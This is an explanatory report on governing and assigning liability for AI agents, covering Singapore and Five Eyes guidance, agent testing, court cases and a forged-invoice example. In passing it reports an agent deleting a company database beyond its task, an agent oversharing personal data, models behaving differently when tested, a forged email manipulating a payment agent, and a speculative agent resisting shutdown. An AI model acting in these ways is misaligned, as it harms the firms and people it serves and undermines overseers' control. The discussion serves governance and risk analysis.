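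Which approach suits a company depends largely on what limits it can enforce. Singapore's is reasonable for a finance department whose payment system can identify the agent, cap its total spending and reject payments to unfamiliar accounts. If the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the company would be safer following the Five Eyes rule and keeping the agent away from payments.

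### Voluntary advice and how to test it

Neither document is binding. The law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes Singapore's as a best-practice guide. Other writers sometimes make it sound stricter. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) states that the framework "requires" every agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, but IMDA lists this among the practices that organisations should consider. NIST's identity project also includes this idea.

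Voluntary advice can still influence what others expect of a company. Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will increase and recommends that organisations keep records of how they reduced the risks. A company that lets its agent pay suppliers despite the Five Eyes advice would benefit from recording its reasons, the limits it set and its test results.

Some recommendations are easy to test. Staff can present an unregistered key and see whether the system refuses it, or have the agent attempt a payment just above its limit. The property company City Developments had outside testers check whether its internal agent enforced limits on who could see what. They used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. From the restricted accounts, they asked increasingly indirect questions, such as one about a hotel's revenue from a property employee's account,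 and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

It is harder to test whether oversight is "meaningful" or whether an agent stops whenever it should. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Small changes in wording can alter the results, tests capture only part of real working conditions, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A company that passes its own tests can therefore be confident about the cases it tried, but much less confident about cases it didn't try.

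Imperfect tests can still find problems. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes appeared to assume that it had to pass on everything it received. The testers could then consider giving it a more specific instruction, though a form that accepted only the necessary fields would have been a firmer safeguard.

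Singapore has since made testing easier. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA released a starter kit on 14 October. The kit covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including which software tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA also announced the first five accredited AI testing companies, including PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering, which tested City Developments' agent. Accreditation concerns the testers' competence and finances, so hiring one of them doesn't certify the company's agent.

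### Does following the advice prevent incidents?

Neither document offers evidence that companies following it have fewer incidents. IMDA's case studies mostly describe designs, savings or test results. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The software company Cyber Sierra cut the time a security questionnaire takes from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These figures help explain why companies want agents, but they don't show whether the safeguards reduced harm.

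A single company would find it difficult to measure that because serious failures are probably rare. Suppose an agent does harm in one run out of 10,000 and the recommended safeguards would halve that rate. A study would need about 470,000 runs with the safeguards and another 470,000 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company whose agent pays 200 bills each working day, one per run, would need more than nine years to complete either half. Pooling records from many companies would be faster if they all counted incidents the same way.

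Until such figures exist, the case for some individual measures is stronger than the case for either framework as a whole. Even without a statistical study, it is clear that a token that could only change web domains would have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the database. The benefit of user training or a governance committee is harder to establish without data, and could be large or small.

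### Criticism and revision

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism, that Singapore's framework and several others assume good design can make meaningful human accountability possible. It presents a theorem on the limits of assigning accountability in groups of people and agents. The problem appears in an example from the Five Eyes agencies, where several agents approve payments together and nobody can tell which decision caused a mistake because the logs are fragmented.

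The criticism is weaker for a simple system. If one invoice agent acts under one manager's authority and the payment system logs each request, the company can usually establish what happened. It can also decide in advance that the manager is responsible for the outcome, whichever step goes wrong. That is fair to the manager only if she can limit or stop the agent. The criticism is therefore a good reason to keep systems small enough to investigate, and to be wary of dividing work among many agents merely because the software allows it.

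Both documents may also become outdated quickly. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. Their warning was about attacks that use advanced AI, but a company that set its agent's limits in May has the same reason to review them.

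IMDA calls its framework a living document, though *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, lists the June update as the latest. The government is considering further changes, according to the digital minister's position reported on 6 October in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The next day, a senior minister of state told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). In November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners. Singapore's financial regulator intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on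 agents would be useful.

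## Who answers for what an agent does?

A company can legally ignore voluntary guidance, but it may still owe money to people its agent harms. The software can't pay them or appear in court, so any claim has to be against a company or a person.

### Why software is not an agent in law

A legal agent agrees to act under a principal's control, can create obligations for the principal, and owes the principal loyalty, care and honesty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, under which only a person can be an agent or a principal. A person here means a human being, a government body, or an organisation that can hold legal rights and obligations.

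The invoice agent is none of these, because it can't consent to the role and would have no money to pay damages if it broke a duty of loyalty. Payroll software can't be a legal agent either, although the payroll company that runs it can be another company's legal agent.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the literature, reports one scholar's call to amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. Such a change could let companies avoid liability, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. The review also notes that this debate relies heavily on common law, so the arguments may not apply in countries such as France or Japan.

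### The chatbot at Air Canada

The best-known case in which a company tried to distance itself from its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

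Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description is his, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

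The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot was also an AI tool, since it changed nothing until Moffatt acted on its answer.

A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves. In both cases, the company based its defence on the tool assumption, and the court or tribunal did not accept that the reader should have caught the mistake.

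### Decisions about systems that act

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled on a more active system. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It found Amazon unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

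The reasoning depends on how Comet works, which China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) describes. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's computer and sends screenshots and the user's request to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court views the assistant as a tool. So a system that is an agent in the technical sense can still be a tool in law.

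A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts websites from its vendor's data centre, and the judges noted the limits of their holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). They ruled on hacking claims at an early stage of the case, which doesn't settle who pays if an agent orders the wrong thing. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Legal guides written between March and August describe the district court's view, which is now out of date.

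The ruling is good for Perplexity but less so for companies that use agents. If the user is the one who accesses a website, a company whose purchasing agent enters a supplier's site without permission may itself face the hacking claim. The risk may extend to criminal law. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026), a presidential order in June directed the Department of Justice to prioritise cases of AI-enabled hacking.

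Vendors can be liable too. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants. A federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, the vendor, could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Under that theory, the legal agent is the company rather than its software, because the company can owe duties and pay damages.

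### Contracts that software makes

Under US law, software can make a contract without anyone reading it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract between their companies even if nobody at either company knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

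An electronic agent is not an agent in law, despite its name. The official commentary on UETA calls it a tool and makes the person who uses it responsible for the results. The drafters recognised that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if they did.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 boxes of paper from a supplier's automated system when the office needed 500. The company can't cancel the order merely by showing that nobody approved it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with a program that offered no chance to correct them, but this doesn't help a company whose own program made the mistake. The company would have to rely on general contract law, for example by showing that the supplier had reason to know the order was wrong.

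Patel argues in *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* that commerce law was built for human actors. That is only partly true of making contracts, which UETA covers. But UETA's rule is riskier for a company that uses an AI agent, because the agent may accept terms that nobody at the company had considered.

Companies may also have to honour promises that exceed an agent's internal limits. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if its own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to make this argument about AI agents on company websites. If a refund agent has a £100 limit but offers a customer £400, the customer can argue that nothing on the site disclosed the limit. A company may also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits, for example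 by using extra paper the agent ordered. To be safe, the surrounding software should block an excessive offer before the customer sees it.

### Blaming the software

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

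The practical effect may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of anyone winning with this defence and described only one attempt, Air Canada's. People who sue must still prove every part of their claim. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. California Legislature records show that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affects. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault.

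Suppose a personnel agent emails applicants' records to a stranger. In California, the employer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the email, or that the vendor's latest update was to blame. The foreseeability argument becomes harder to make as more incidents become public. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

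Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. This is a commentator's prediction, not a commission rule.

### What the EU requires of deployers

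The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties before anything goes wrong, though the main ones apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it generates, generally for at least six months. *Final Authority in AI Governance* notes that the provider specifies the oversight measures, but the deployer can organise its own staff and resources to implement them.

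The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, not by whether they operate on their own. Software that ranks job applicants is on its high-risk list even if a recruiter makes every decision. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent probably falls outside Article 26 even when it pays bills by itself. A company that used the Act as its only guide could therefore supervise its recruitment tool more closely than an agent with access to its bank account.

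Deployers should also take the start date for the main high-risk requirements from the current text of the regulation, not from a guide written before the summer. In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka gave the date as 2 August 2026. But the European Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

### Kolt's use of agency theory

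Software can't be a legal agent, but companies hand work to it for the same reasons they hand work to people. Kolt therefore uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify four problems that can arise, without claiming that the law applies directly to AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats agency law as a description of harms to avoid.

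A principal usually knows less than the agent about the agent's abilities and work. A human agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the job. A company could ask its AI invoice agent to do the same, but Kolt notes that researchers can't yet reliably determine what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

**Discretion.** No instruction covers every case. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which products it may sell or how it may market them. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal wants. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask for clarification.

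A human agent owes the principal loyalty and must not profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side or misuse confidential information. An AI agent has no financial interests of its own, but the private company that builds it does. For example, a purchasing agent built by a firm that also runs an online marketplace might favour sellers there. The buyer might not notice, because each purchase would look reasonable by itself.

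**Delegation.** A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AI agents can create other agents or pass work to them within seconds. It is then unclear whether the second agent should report problems to the first agent or to the person who started the work.

Kolt then examines three traditional remedies: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Neither a bonus nor the threat of dismissal works on an AI agent. Developers could train an agent to value money, but as Oliver observes, this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also target the wrong problem. An agent that gives a customer the wrong refund policy often lacks competence rather than motivation, and a bonus wouldn't fix that.

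Monitoring has the same problems of speed and scale as human approval. If developers trained an agent to value its freedom so that it feared sanctions, it might resist being switched off. Switching off even an ordinary agent can harm a business that depends on it.

These limits are a reason to direct sanctions at the people and companies behind an agent. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The vendor of an invoice agent can test how its model handles forged emails, while the company that uses the agent can cap its payments. A fair rule might hold each company responsible for the precautions it controlled.

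### The case for ordinary law

Courts may not need a theory of AI agents to hold companies responsible for what their software does. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, and the California committee argues that this gives companies a reason to test and monitor their systems. Agency law similarly makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A court could apply the same standard to a company that gave software too much access.

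US judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a personnel agent has a 4% chance each year of leaking applicants' records, which would cost the applicants £200,000. A filter on outgoing files costs £1,500 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. The reduction is 3.5 percentage points, so the filter prevents an expected £7,000 of harm a year. Since that is more than the filter costs, a company that didn't use it would be careless.

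The weakness of this approach is the remaining 0.5%. If the records leak despite the filter and every other reasonable precaution, the company has not been negligent and the applicants may bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

If a company instead employs a clerk who carelessly emails the records to a stranger in the course of her job, the company is generally liable even if it trained and supervised her well. Replacing her with software could therefore leave the applicants worse off. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Courts could prevent that by holding the company liable whenever the AI agent's conduct falls short of a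 careful clerk's.

Product liability covers only some of the harm an agent can cause. It can hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness, but US law mostly limits it to injuries and property damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software but compensates only individuals. A business that loses money because of a vendor's agent will usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

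### Owners, departments and directors

A company can be liable to outsiders without knowing which of its staff should have prevented the harm. Giving each agent a named owner helps, if that person can change its permissions, read its logs and stop it without first asking another department. When an owner leaves, someone else should take over the agent. If nobody does, the company could have the agent stop automatically, just as it would close the owner's account.

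The owner still needs help from other people. In the invoice example, the finance department should decide which bills the agent may pay, the security team should issue its credentials, and the vendor should supply the records needed to investigate a mistake. *Final Authority in AI Governance* argues that the deployer should make the final decision on important actions because it bears the consequences. Its author works for a company and promotes his own governance design, but the argument fits a payment agent well.

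Mistakes are most likely where teams' responsibilities meet. The finance department may ask for the agent to be allowed to update supplier records, and the security team may approve this because the request came from the right manager. Each team has done its part, but neither may have considered that the agent can now change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account. The company could require the agent's owner to review all its permissions together whenever someone adds one.

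Directors have a more limited duty. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Since *Caremark* in 1996, Delaware courts have required directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and not to ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than poor judgement.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's central risk. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another Delaware court held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight.

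These cases didn't involve AI, so it is uncertain how they apply to agents. They suggest that a board should receive regular reports if agents handle something essential to the company, such as customers' money at a payments firm. The reports could cover serious incidents, blocked attempts and agents without an owner, and the minutes should show that directors discussed them. An agent that books meeting rooms hardly needs the board's attention. Delaware courts have also been more willing to find that directors breached this duty by ignoring lawbreaking than by accepting business risks. A board that ignored repeated reports of an agent leaking personal data would therefore be more likely to be held liable than one whose agent bought too much paper.

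### One wrongful payment from the clerk to the board

Suppose a forged email leads the invoice agent to change the account number for the supplier, Harlow Paper. The clerk then approves the £12,000 payment, and the money goes to a fraudster.

| Who | Part in the payment | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Approved the request | Skipping a check, if the company had told her to make it and given her the means |
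| Finance manager, as the agent's owner | Let the agent edit supplier records and prepare payments | Allowing that combination without an independent check |
| Security team | Issued a credential that covered both | Granting access without asking how the agent would use it |
| Vendor | Supplied an agent that trusted a forged email | Breaking a promise in its contract, such as one about security testing |
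| Company | Used the agent | Harlow Paper's unpaid bill |
| Chief financial officer | Ran the finance department | Ignoring earlier warnings about altered accounts |
| Board | Oversaw the company's reporting systems | Failing in bad faith to set up such a system or act on its warnings |

Harlow Paper has the simplest claim. It delivered the goods and hasn't been paid, so the company still owes it £12,000, whether a clerk or an agent sent the first payment to the wrong place. Harlow doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Unless the company recovers the first £12,000 from the bank, an insurer or the fraudster, it will have paid for the paper twice.

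The clerk is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. But if her screen didn't show that the agent had changed the account that morning, disciplining her wouldn't prevent the next fraud. The company would learn more by asking why the finance manager and the security team hadn't separated the two permissions or required a phone call to the supplier, either of which could have prevented this one.

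The loss alone is far too small to put the directors at risk of liability. It might matter later if the chief financial officer reported ten similar payments and the board did nothing, but shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

The company could also try to recover the money from the vendor, but many software contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. With such a cap and fees of £20,000 a year, the company could in principle recover the full £12,000. If the agent made 40 such payments overnight, the company would lose £480,000 and could recover only about 4% of it. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the Liability Gap Your Contracts May Not Cover* (2026) warns of contracts that remove any meaningful recovery when the stakes are highest.

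The company may have difficulty proving even the smaller claim, because it would need to know what the agent had read, which version of the model was running and why the agent acted on the email. Clifford Chance points out that older technology contracts were written for software that works under human direction and include little about a customer's right to logs or explanations. The customer must still justify the agent's behaviour to regulators, auditors and courts. A company should therefore negotiate access to those records before it connects the agent to its bank, because the vendor will have little reason to hand over evidence against itself after a loss.
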